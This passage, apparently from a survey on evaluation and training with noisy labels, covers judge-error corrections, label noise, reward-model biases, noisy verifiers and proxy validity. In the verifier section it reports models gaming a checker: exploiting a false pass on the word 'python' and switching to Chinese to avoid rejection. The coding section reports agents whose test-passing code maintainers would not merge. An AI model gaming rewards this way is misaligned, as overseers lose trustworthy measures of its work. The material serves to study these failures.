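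The raw scores put the wrong model first. The shared correction more than doubled the error in the estimated gap between the models, and its interval still clearly excluded the true gap. Using separate error rates removed this false confidence, but the resulting interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ ranked the models correctly but made the lead three times too large. Because J was so close to zero, its estimate for Gemma relied almost entirely on the trusted sample, and Gemma probably did better on those questions than on the rest.

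Most of the difference in J came from correct answers, where the judge passed 99% of Qwen's and only 75% of Gemma's. Bias towards the judge's own model family can't be the general explanation, because a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, was also much stricter with Gemma 3 than with Qwen. Part of the low J may come from the set-up. The judge was told to pass only accurate and sufficient reasoning, but the answer key gave credit for the right letter, so failing a lucky guess counted as a judging error.

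Fiedler therefore recommends checking J for each model, and the difference between the two values, before trusting any correction. A shared correction is hard to defend if the interval for that difference excludes zero, and it can still fail if the interval includes zero. In mathematics, for example, the two models were only 0.3 points apart and Mistral Large's J didn't differ clearly between them, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

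A raw comparison can also be right by luck. With Mistral Large as the judge, Gemma's raw lead in law was 2.5 points, close to its true lead of 2.6. But the judge scored the two models at 72% and 70%, when their true accuracies were 33% and 31%. The lead was nearly right because the judge overrated both models by about the same amount, 39 points.

### When the raw score is safer

A correction replaces a fixed error with a random one, and the random one can be larger. Model A's raw score of 68% is 4.7 points too high. With 200 trusted labels, the standard error of its corrected score is about 5 points, so the correction gains almost nothing. With 50 labels, the standard error is about 9 points, and the raw score would usually be closer to the truth. For model B, whose raw score is 20 points too high, the correction is worthwhile with either number of labels.

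The company can't know in advance how far off its raw score is, but there are several situations in which it shouldn't rely on a Rogan–Gladen correction:

- J is close to zero, or its interval includes zero. The formula then divides by a number that might be nothing but noise.

- The trusted sample has too few answers of one kind. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* checked whether items that models recommended really existed in a catalogue. For one film catalogue, the judge's specificity rested on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.

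- The trusted sample is harder or easier than the answers being scored. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), the error rates came from a full test set and the scores from easier parts of it. Many corrected accuracies exceeded 100%, so the study kept the raw figures as its main results.

- The only available error rates come from another model. The raw ranking may be wrong, but a shared correction can't fix it and will make the gap look larger.

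In these cases, it is better to report that "the judge passed 68% of the answers" than to call 68% the model's accuracy. The report should also give the sensitivity, specificity and J, with their intervals and the size of the trusted sample. If that sample was drawn at random from the model's own answers and isn't tiny, its plain average estimates accuracy better than the raw pass rate does.

When a judge makes almost only one kind of mistake, its raw rate can also serve as a limit on the true rate. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) used a judge that rarely flagged an answer wrongly but missed many that it should have flagged, so the study could report its raw rate of 10.91% as "at least 10.91%". If the judge flags nothing, the lower limit is zero, which is true but useless. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge found no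 defects in a batch of conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23, and no correction can recover those defects from the judge's output.

If the comparison matters, labelling the replies on both sides directly may be simplest. For another pair of prompts, Crayton's scorer gave a difference of 11.3 points. The Rogan–Gladen correction gave 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. The more careful rater's labels on the same replies gave 7.0, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8.

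### Answers that have no single right verdict

Sensitivity and specificity make sense only if every answer in the trusted sample has a right verdict. Lee and colleagues assume that people either agree or settle their differences by a fixed procedure. Suppose instead that 60% of doctors would pass an answer and the trusted label comes from one doctor chosen at random. A judge that passes the answer agrees with most doctors but has a 40% chance of being marked wrong. A trusted sample with many such answers will give a low J even if the judge's verdict always matches the majority's.

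Contested items can also make a judge look better than people. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-examined three software benchmarks on which several people had rated each item. One contained commit messages, the short notes programmers write to describe code changes. Six people rated how well each message explained the reason for the change, and on half of the messages their ratings differed by at least two points on a five-point scale.

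On those contested messages, GPT-4's agreement with the median human rating was 0.63 (Krippendorff's alpha), while the raters' agreement with each other was only 0.40. But a median of six ratings is steadier than one person's rating, so it is easier to agree with. When He and colleagues compared each person with the median of the other five, agreement rose to 0.57, which was not statistically significantly different from GPT-4's.

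Selecting items because people disagreed on them creates a further bias, since it guarantees low agreement among those people. GPT-4-turbo appeared to beat people by a wide margin on contested summaries of code. In a test by He and colleagues, one of the three human raters then took the judge's place, and the other two determined which summaries were contested. That person also appeared to beat the other two, and by more than GPT-4-turbo did on the same summaries. GPT-4-turbo's apparent advantage is therefore not evidence that it judged better than a person would.

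Across all items, the original studies' top-rated judges agreed with the human ratings less than a typical person did, although the difference on one small benchmark could have been due to chance. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better than those older judges. For contested items, He and colleagues recommend reporting results separately and keeping human review.

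A team scoring contested answers can estimate the average share of people who would pass each answer, instead of the share of answers that are correct. PPI++ can estimate this because its formula works for any average. Several annotators label each answer in the trusted sample, and an answer passed by six of ten annotators counts as 0.6.

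## Training on wrong and inconsistent labels

Faulty labels used in training change the model itself, whereas a developer can often calculate how far they distort an evaluation score and correct for it. Scattered mistakes tend to cancel out over many examples, so models can learn well even when many labels are wrong. Mistakes that follow a pattern don't cancel out, because the model can learn the pattern.

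### Three patterns of label noise

Suppose the company with the medical assistant trains a classifier to sort patients' messages into urgent and routine. Its label noise could take any of these forms:

| Noise | What the error depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Nothing | Annotators press the wrong key on one message in ten |
| Class-dependent | The true class | Annotators mark urgent messages as routine more often than the reverse |
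| Item-dependent | The particular message | Annotators miss emergencies that patients describe calmly |

Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, describe class-dependent noise with a noise transition matrix, T. Each row is a true class, and each entry is the chance that an item of that class receives a particular label:

| True class | Labelled urgent | Labelled routine |
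|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Routine | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Suppose annotators label 70% of urgent messages and 5% of routine ones as urgent. Among messages whose wording suggests a 60% chance that the patient needs urgent care, they will label 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 44% as urgent. A classifier trained on these labels learns to predict 44% for such messages, so with a 50% cutoff it classifies them as routine.

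Forward correction leaves the labels alone and changes what training compares them with. The classifier outputs p, its estimate of the chance that a message is truly urgent. Training uses T to convert p into the share of "urgent" labels that annotators would give:

0.70p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.65p

The loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) for a message labelled urgent is then −log(0.05 + 0.65p). The fit is best when 0.05 + 0.65p equals 0.44, which gives the correct p = 0.60. After training, the company drops the conversion and uses p directly. The 0.65 is the annotators' Youden's J, and the calculation applies the Rogan–Gladen correction to each message instead of to a whole test.

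Backward correction instead multiplies the losses by the inverse of T. Patrini and colleagues proved that, if T is known, either method leads to the same best classifier as clean labels would. Forward correction worked better in their experiments. Estimating T was the hard part. A trusted sample can supply it, and so can messages that are certainly urgent, if the data contain any. The share of those messages labelled routine is the 0.30 in the matrix.

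T can't represent item-dependent noise, where the error rate varies among items with the same true label. If annotators miss 10% of dramatic emergencies and 60% of calmly described ones, the overall miss rate may be 30%, but a correction based on 30% will be too strong for the dramatic messages and too weak for the calm ones.

### How much random noise can a model tolerate?

With two classes and a share f of labels flipped at random, a message whose probability of being urgent is p gets an "urgent" label with probability (1 − 2f)p + f. For any f below one half, this is above 50% exactly when p is, so the best decision for each message stays the same. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, generalized this result to K classes, proving that certain neural networks, given enough data, reach the best possible accuracy if the rate of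 uniform noise is below (K − 1)/K. For ten classes that limit is 90%, the point at which the right label stops being the most common one.

Neural networks can memorise wrong labels, so it was once unclear whether they could learn the right ones from noisy data. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reported that standard image networks easily fitted completely random labels, although they did no better than chance on new images. But in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues added 100 randomly labelled examples for every clean one in a set of handwritten digits and still got over 90% accuracy. If the random labels were spread evenly over the ten digits, 11 of every 101 examples of a digit had the right label and 10 had each wrong one. Learning from such a small difference required a considerably larger dataset.

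Part of the explanation is that networks often learn simple structure before they fit noise, as *Memorization in image classification* (2026) notes. The paper also found that networks that had memorised the same random labels still differed substantially on unseen images.

Language models are less forgiving when the training set is limited. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) flipped labels in a task that sorts reviews into positive and negative. These are the resulting accuracies:

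| Labels flipped | GPT-2 | Qwen2-0.5B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 94.4% | 94.1% |
| 20% | 90.7% | 90.7% | 91.6% |
| 30% | 88.8% | 81.6% | 95.1% |
| 40% | 75.5% | 57.7% | 85.1% |

With 40% of the labels flipped, Qwen2's accuracy fell most of the way to the 50% expected from guessing, although all three models could in principle have recovered from that many flips. Llama-2 did better with 30% of the labels flipped than with clean labels, which suggests that single runs vary by several points. Typing and grammar errors in the reviews changed accuracy by at most half a point.

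The pattern of the errors can matter as much as their number. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, fine-tuned a small model that chooses among named options, such as which department should handle a ticket. They changed some training labels at random and others to the option that trained models most often confused with the right one. They left the test labels alone. Because they also trained on smaller sets of unaltered labels, we can compare the harm from wrong labels with the harm from having fewer:

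| Labels changed, out of 2,818 | Accuracy | Unaltered labels that gave similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 2,818 |
| 20%, at random | 83.5% | Between 987 and 1,413 |
| 40%, at random | 78.2% | Between 281 and 564 |
| 20%, to the confusable option | 79.5% | About 560 |

Replacing a fifth of the labels with an easily confused alternative did about as much harm as discarding four-fifths of the data. Training on a quarter fewer labels did no measurable harm, so deleting the wrong labels, if they could be found, would lose very little. Changing 10% of the labels at random had no detectable effect. These comparisons are rough because each noise level had only one run and the original labels came from a language model.

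Real labeling mistakes may well resemble the harmful kind. A second model disagreed with 3.5% of the test labels, and it chose the confusable option in 16 of its 33 disagreements on multiple-choice items.

### Random flips and consistent leanings in preference data

Developers often train reward models on pairs of answers, each with a label for the answer that an annotator preferred. The usual Bradley–Terry model gives every answer a score. It sets the difference between two scores equal to the log-odds of the preference, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of people who prefer the first answer. If a share f of the choices is flipped at random, the observed share is (1 − 2f)p + f. With f = 0.2, the results are:

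| True preference | Log-odds | Observed preference | Log-odds learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79% | 1.35 |

The answers stay in the same order, but the gaps between them shrink, and the largest gaps shrink most. A reward model trained on these labels would still score the better answer higher, but by too small a margin. The labels also carry less information, so showing that most people prefer the first answer takes about six times as many comparisons when the observed share is 74% as when it is 90%.

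*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested how random labels affect reward models trained on graded preferences. On RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs, accuracy was 84.3% with the original labels, 75.7% when half were replaced with random ones, and 53.2%, close to chance, when all were replaced.

Loss correction works here too. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the loss for a robust version, where ε is the share of flipped labels:

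[(1 − ε) × loss with the label as given − ε × loss with the label reversed] / (1 − 2ε)

This is backward correction for two classes with equal error rates. It fails at ε = 0.5, where the labels contain no information. It also assumes that every pair is equally likely to be flipped, but *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts.

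A consistent bias among annotators is more harmful than random label flips because it can change which answer ranks higher. If accuracy adds 1.0 to the log-odds of a preference and length adds 1.5, annotators will prefer a long, inaccurate answer to a short, accurate one 62% of the time. More data will only make the reward model learn this preference more precisely.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured such leanings by having a language model rewrite answers to be longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, while keeping the rest of the content as similar as possible. They then compared the choices of reward models and model judges with those of three people per pair of answers. The models' choices conflicted with the human majority 39.4% of the time, and more than half the time for vague or jargon-heavy answers. Model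 judges chose the flattering version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about 50%.

Some of this probably came from the labels. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers used a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. In the rewritten pairs, the models scored the list higher 89.5% of the time. This could happen even if training did not exaggerate the annotators' preference, because when two answers have the same content, even a small bonus for lists always decides which scores higher. People liked the lists too, so the models' scores conflicted least with human preferences on this feature. Annotators' choices in the training data leaned only slightly towards jargon, at 54.4%, yet the models' scores for jargon conflicted strongly with people's preferences.

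Bharadwaj and colleagues then added training pairs in which they labelled the padded, flattering or vague version as the worse answer. The models disagreed with the human majority less often, in 32.5% of pairs instead of 39.4%, and their performance on RewardBench stayed about the same. This is a useful gain, but the models still went against most people in about a third of the pairs.

### When an automatic checker makes mistakes

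In mathematics and programming, developers often replace the reward model with an automatic checker that compares answers with an answer key or runs tests. A common training method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question and gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. It then makes the answers above the group's average reward more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose two of eight answers are right. With a perfect checker, the average reward is 0.25, so each right answer gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. (GRPO usually rescales these numbers without changing their signs.) If the checker fails one of the right answers, that answer gets −0.125, and the update makes it less likely. If the checker passes one wrong answer, that answer gets +0.625, the same as each right answer.

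False passes are especially harmful on hard questions. If only one of the eight answers is right and the checker fails it, all eight rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from the question. But if all eight are wrong and the checker passes one, that answer gets +0.875, with no right answer to reinforce alongside it.

If a checker's errors depend only on whether an answer is right, they multiply the useful signal by J on average. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, sets out this result and the supporting experiments. When J is positive, the model learns more slowly. When J is zero it learns nothing, and when J is negative it learns to give wrong answers. At the same J, false passes do more harm than false failures. In one programming experiment, accuracy was 20.8% without checker errors. At J = 0.3, it was 16.0% with mostly false failures and 14.6%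 with mostly false passes.

Some models can learn despite a lot of random noise of this kind. With the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, so that J was only 0.2, Qwen2.5-7B's score on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B was less robust and collapsed with 30% flipped.

Errors that a model can learn to trigger are far more dangerous, even if they are rare at first. One checker in the survey wrongly passed answers containing the word "python", and training with that checker cut accuracy on arithmetic from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the same kind of error occurred only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. Models also learn to avoid having correct answers rejected. One started answering in Chinese because the checker rejected answers in English.

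### Training on wrong answer keys

A wrong answer key can do more harm than random label flips because it rewards one particular mistake. Yet some experiments had suggested that models learn almost as well from wrong keys as from right ones. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) examined the data behind one such result, in which every answer was supposed to be wrong. Eight of the 20 answers they sampled were correct. Some questions had several valid answers, and for others the checker had failed to recognise the same answer in a different form. They then examined the whole dataset and removed 16.4% of it.

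They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on answers that really were wrong. On three groups of mathematics tests, it scored 8.5 to 10 points lower than the same model trained on correct answers, and no better than when it was rewarded just for putting its answer in the required box. With 10% wrong answers, it scored about 1.5 points lower than with correct answers. With 50%, several algorithms meant to cope with noisy rewards did no better than plain GRPO.

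Naturally occurring errors also reduced accuracy. Zhu and Kang examined 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and found that 372 needed correction. Five models trained on the uncorrected examples were 5% to 12% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones.

### Why random rewards sometimes raise scores

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that random rewards, which carry no information about whether an answer is correct, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The random rewards can't have taught the model any mathematics, so researchers have looked for the cause in the base model, the test and the training algorithm.

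One explanation is that training brought out a habit the model already had. Qwen often writes code to work through problems, which usually helps. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that the share of answers using code rose from about 65% to over 90% with uninformative rewards. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the shift to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can move a word's probability. If the limit is a 20% increase, a word with probability 0.02 can rise only to 0.024, but a word with probability 0.9 can never reach its limit, because that would be above 1. Clipping can therefore favour what the model was already likely to do.

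Another explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test questions. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, and it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Both models' rates were zero on a benchmark released later. When Wu and colleagues trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic, only correct rewards gave steady gains.

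A low starting score can also exaggerate the gain. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much worse with the official chat format than without it, so part of the apparent improvement came from adjusting to the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model claimed to reason better after training should at least beat the base model with a good prompt.

Neither clipping nor memorised test questions fully explains the gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both explanations and links the gains to the strength of the starting model, because a strong model produces fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) got gains on synthetic problems, which the model could not have memorised. They also trained an earlier and a later version of OLMo-2 on the same two sets of answers, with the same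 random rewards. With one set, the later version gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier version 0.6. With the other set, they gained 13.7 and 2.9 points respectively. The quality of the answers can't explain the difference, since both versions learned from the same ones.

In another experiment, they replaced the questions with random symbols. When they kept an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. The best run overstates the method's performance, though, because identifying it requires knowing the right answers.

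Researchers still dispute the exact mechanism, but the studies broadly agree that the base model matters. A higher score after training is therefore weak evidence that the labels were good. To test whether the labels produced the gain, a team can train with random rewards and with rewards for format alone, then measure how much of the gain remains on new questions and in other model families.

### The HH-RLHF audit

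Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset of human choices between two chatbot replies, has 160,800 training pairs and 8,552 test pairs. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) audited both parts in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*. For each pair, they showed a language model similar conversations with their labels and measured how much this changed the probability it gave to the recorded choice. They flagged the most extreme cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each flagged pair with the similar pair that contradicted it most and judged whether either label was wrong.

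In one test pair, a user who had been drinking thought they were fine to drive. The annotator preferred a reply that suggested they try driving to find out. The rejected reply suggested taking a bus or an Uber.

Gemini confirmed 191 errors among 450 flagged test pairs and their neighbours. Song and colleagues then also used Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8. At least two of the three models confirmed 118 errors, and all three confirmed 38. The models differed mainly in how bad a choice had to be before they labelled it an error.

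The audit found errors in between 0.4% and 2.2% of the test, depending on the standard. The true share could be much higher, because Gemini also faulted 18.4% of randomly chosen pairs, which would be nearly 1,600 pairs across the whole test. No people rechecked the labels, so some of these "errors" may be preferences that differ from the models' judgments.

On the 191 confirmed errors, three other models disagreed with the human label 73% to 83% of the time, compared with about 37% across the whole test. Part of that gap arises because the method flags labels to which a language model assigns low probability. On flagged pairs that Gemini had cleared, the same three models still disagreed with the label 53% to 61% of the time.

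For the training data, the team made three cleaned versions and trained Qwen3.5-9B on each with DPO. The table gives the share of test pairs in which the trained model favoured the labelled answer:

| Training data | Original test | Test with errors repaired | 142 reversed test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.45% | 69.18% | 69.0% |
| Confirmed errors deleted | 68.76% | 69.57% | 71.8% |
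| All flagged pairs deleted, no arbiter | 68.79% | 69.71% | 72.5% |
| Wrong labels flipped, hopeless pairs deleted | 68.96% | 69.77% | 70.4% |

Repairing the data changed scores little overall. The best gain on the full test was about half a point. A second run on the repaired data scored only 68.55% on the original test, although it used an earlier version of the training software. A better-controlled comparison continued training from a shared checkpoint five times with each dataset. In that comparison, repair added 3.6 points on the 142 reversed labels, a consistent improvement, but only 0.15 points on the whole repaired test.

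The small gain makes sense because the model trained on the original data had already learned from the many correctly labelled pairs to rank the answers correctly in many of the mislabelled ones. By the end of training, its ranking matched the recorded choice in only 41% of the confirmed training errors, compared with 71% of a clean sample.

### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | Suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
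| Relabelling | Questions with a right answer | Adds the reviewer's own mistakes |
| Filtering | Large datasets with plenty of similar items | Removes rare and difficult items |
| Corrected or robust loss | Random or class-dependent noise with a known rate | Fails when errors depend on the item |
| Label distributions | Questions on which people really differ | Preserves carelessness and shared leanings |

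Relabelling keeps the item and can turn a harmful example into a useful one. In the studies Gupta and Joshi reviewed, relabelling was the only remedy that worked for wrong answer keys in reinforcement learning. If the key is right but the checker is too strict, a small model can recheck just the rejected answers. One such system added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer.

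Relabelling is harder to justify for preferences. *RLTHF* (2025) flipped the 25% of labels in HH-RLHF that a trained model rejected, and got a better model than with the original labels. Song and colleagues flipped or deleted only about 2.4% of the pairs. Many of *RLTHF*'s flips may therefore have replaced a minority's preferences with the model's predictions.

Filtering needs less certainty about each label. Confident learning can flag the labels that may be wrong. In the HH-RLHF audit, deleting every flagged pair without using an arbiter gave most of the benefit, even though over half of those pairs had passed Gemini's review. The team kept prompts with few close neighbours, since an unusual question can look like a labelling mistake.

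*Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, lists other ways to change the loss, such as weighting suspect examples less or blending each label with the model's own prediction. These need no new labels, but they depend on assumptions about the noise. Gupta and Joshi describe a forward correction for reinforcement learning that raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when an answer's format affected whether it was wrongly marked as a failure. With real checkers, the correction added only 1.2 to 2.8 points. It failed when wrong answer keys matched the model's mistakes, even when given the true error rates.

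A label distribution keeps the disagreement that a majority vote discards. If 60% of annotators prefer answer A, the training target for A can be 60% instead of 100%.

None of these methods removes a bias that all the annotators share. Removing it requires different evidence, such as Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs of rewritten answers or judgments from a grader who can check the facts.

### Why a test needs cleaner labels

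A training item affects only the model, and thousands of other items can outweigh it, whereas each test item counts directly towards the score. A model trained on two-class labels, 20% of them flipped at random, might still reach 95% accuracy. On a test with the same noise, it would score 0.6 × 95% + 20% = 77%, and a model with 90% accuracy would score 74%. Clean test labels would be needed to tell how well the training had worked.

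A pair like the drink-driving one would probably do little harm among 160,000 others in training, but this one is in the test set, where any model that recommends the bus is marked wrong. On the original HH-RLHF test, training on the best cleaned dataset gave a score 0.51 points higher than training on the uncleaned one, a difference of about 44 pairs, while Gemini disputed 191 of the test labels. Removing those 191 pairs didn't change the ranking of the four training sets, but it could easily have reversed it. A team that can check only a few hundred labels should start with the test set.

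## Testing whether a proxy tracks the target quantity

The company with the medical assistant could correct every label in its written exam without learning whether a higher score means better care for patients. To find out, it has to collect evidence about the patients and compare that evidence with the score.

These checks run roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive:

1. Write down the target quantity so precisely that two people could measure it separately and get similar results. "Better care" is too vague. "The patient reached a service that could treat the problem, within the time a panel of doctors considers safe" is something a researcher can look up.
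2. Measure it directly on a random sample. Nurses could phone 300 users a week after they used the assistant.
3. Compare it with the proxy across items (did the answers that passed lead to better care than those that failed?) and across systems (do assistants with higher scores bring better care on average?).
4. Repeat the comparison within subgroups, such as patients who write in a second language, and among the top-scoring systems alone.
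5. Make a change that raises the proxy, and see whether the target quantity rises too.
6. Compare the proxy with later outcomes, such as emergency admissions over the next six months.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in model evaluation, adds that authors should state which population and decision a score is meant for. A score might be good enough to choose between two versions of the assistant but useless for deciding whether it can replace a telephone helpline.

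The third check has two parts because a proxy can pass one and fail the other. A model judge might rank each assistant's answers well but give ten extra points to everything written by the most confident-sounding assistant. It would then do well across items but still rank the wrong assistant first. Conversely, a crude test may be little better than chance on a single answer but rank the assistants correctly when its scores are averaged over 5,000 answers.

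### Passing the tests and getting the code accepted

Measuring the target quantity directly on a sample can quickly expose a gap between it and the proxy. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a model that submitted work in every trial but, according to an outside check, had solved the task in only 44% of them. Submitting work is clearly different from solving a task, but it is much easier to mistake passing a project's tests for writing useful code.

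METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, ran an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects (*Research Update*, 2025). The agent's code passed the tests 38% of the time, but when METR's staff reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand, they found none ready to merge into the projects.

But only four of those 15 had passed the tests. None of the four was accepted, which by the Wilson formula is compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to 49%. The four needed an estimated 26 minutes of extra work each, mostly on documentation, formatting and their own tests. The original programmers had taken 1.3 hours per task on average, so the agent had done a good part of the work.

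METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is more convincing because its reviewers decide what gets merged in real projects. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes by five models, all but 31 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. METR also included 47 of the original human changes, which the projects had merged long before, and didn't tell the maintainers who had written each change.

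The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so their decisions are a noisy measure of the target quantity. METR adjusted for this by dividing the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, which reduced the average gap between test score and acceptance rate from 34.9 points to 24.2. These figures imply that the models passed the tests on roughly 58% of tasks and that the maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

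The adjustment amounts to the Rogan–Gladen correction with a sensitivity of 0.68 and a perfect specificity. Maintainers who reject a third of good changes probably also accept a few bad ones, in which case 33% is too high. The 68% is also uncertain, since with 47 changes its 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%. That uncertainty alone would put the gap anywhere from 15 to 29 points. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests, but audits have since found that some of those tests reject good code, which could make 33% too low.

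Even so, a gap remains between the test results and the maintainers' decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person about 50 minutes when judged by the tests, but about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers' decisions. The models had one attempt and no chance to respond to a reviewer, so METR does not treat the result as a limit on their abilities. Subtracting 24 points from a current model's score would also be unjustified, because the newest model in the study came out in 2025. The evidence that the gap is growing is weak, and the trend mostly vanishes if the comparison includes only models that led the field when they came out.

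### Noise and a narrow range can hide a good proxy

The usual summary of such a comparison is a correlation, and noise in either measure lowers it. If the errors in the two measures are independent, they don't change how the measures move together, but they do widen the spread of each. The correlation therefore shrinks. The psychologist Charles Spearman published a correction for this in 1904, now called the correction for attenuation:

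correlation without noise = observed correlation / √(reliability of the proxy × reliability of the target measure)

Reliability here is a number from 0 to 1, the share of the variation in a measure that reflects real differences.

Suppose the company finds a correlation of 0.45 between its exam-style scores for individual answers and nurses' ratings of the care that followed. The ratings have a reliability of 0.6 and the scores 0.9. The square root of 0.6 × 0.9 is 0.73, which is the correlation the company would expect to find if the scores tracked quality of care perfectly apart from measurement error. Dividing 0.45 by 0.73 gives a corrected correlation of about 0.61.

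But 0.61 is the estimated correlation for a score without noise, which the company doesn't have. To judge the score it will use, the company should correct only for the noise in the ratings, which gives 0.45 / √0.6 = 0.58. The correction also magnifies sampling error. With 100 patients, the 95% interval runs from 0.28 to 0.59 for the observed correlation and from 0.38 to 0.81 for the fully corrected one.

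The correction can make the estimate worse if the two measures share errors. If the nurses read the assistant's answer before rating the patient's care, a confident tone could raise both the rating and the score. The observed correlation would then be too high, and dividing it by 0.73 would raise it further.

A narrow range of scores has a similar effect to noise. Suppose exam score and quality of care correlate 0.8 across all the assistants on the market, whose scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. Among the leaders the standard deviation is 3 points, so the ratio of the two, u, is 0.3. If care rises with score in a straight line and the scatter around the line is constant, the correlation r among all assistants becomes this among the leaders:

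r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²) = 0.24 / √0.418 ≈ 0.37

A low correlation among the leaders therefore doesn't prove that the exam has stopped working at the top, but the exam gives a buyer little help in choosing among them. If the correlation among the leaders were clearly negative, the narrow range couldn't explain it, and the company would need to look for something that raises scores without improving care.

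### A common cause can flatter a bad one

A correlation can also overstate how well a proxy tracks its target, because both may depend on a third quantity. Suppose a safety benchmark correlates 0.8 with general capability across models, and safety in real use correlates 0.7 with capability. If capability is the only link between them, the benchmark and real safety will correlate 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. A developer might conclude from this that the benchmark tracks safety, but a chemistry exam that correlated 0.8 with capability could produce the same figure.

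This is why convergent evidence (agreement with measures of the same thing) needs to be paired with discriminant evidence (weaker agreement with measures of other things). The 0.56 would count as convergent evidence, but the 0.8 fails the discriminant check.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, ran the discriminant check on many safety benchmarks. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of ability and combined them into one capability score, using the weighted sum along which the models differed most. This single score captured 71% of the variation. They then calculated its rank correlation with each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer:

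| Benchmark | What it is supposed to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding social stereotypes | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

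The ability tests correlated 0.68 with one another on average, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlated more strongly with general capability than ability tests typically did with each other. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the team's summary, reports high correlations for around half of the benchmarks. The team calls it "safetywashing" to present such gains in capability as progress on safety.

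One reply is that capability may itself make models safer. An assistant that knows more pharmacology will recommend fewer fatal doses, and statistically removing capability from its safety score would remove that benefit. Ren and colleagues accept that capable systems cause fewer accidents. They object that if a benchmark's scores rise with every larger model, the benchmark can't show whether safety research added anything. The correlations are good evidence for that narrower point.

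A low correlation with capability proves much less, because random numbers would also have a correlation near zero. Discriminant evidence is therefore useful only alongside convergent evidence. Whether a measure is suitable also depends on its use. The Brier score, which penalises confident mistakes, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy across language models, so it is a poor way to compare how well different models estimate their own uncertainty. It can still be a fair way to compare methods of adjusting one model's confidence.

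### Benchmarks that resemble each other for the wrong reason

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure, and kept 48 of them for the main analysis. If the benchmarks do measure those concepts, benchmarks of the same concept should rank models more similarly than benchmarks of different concepts.

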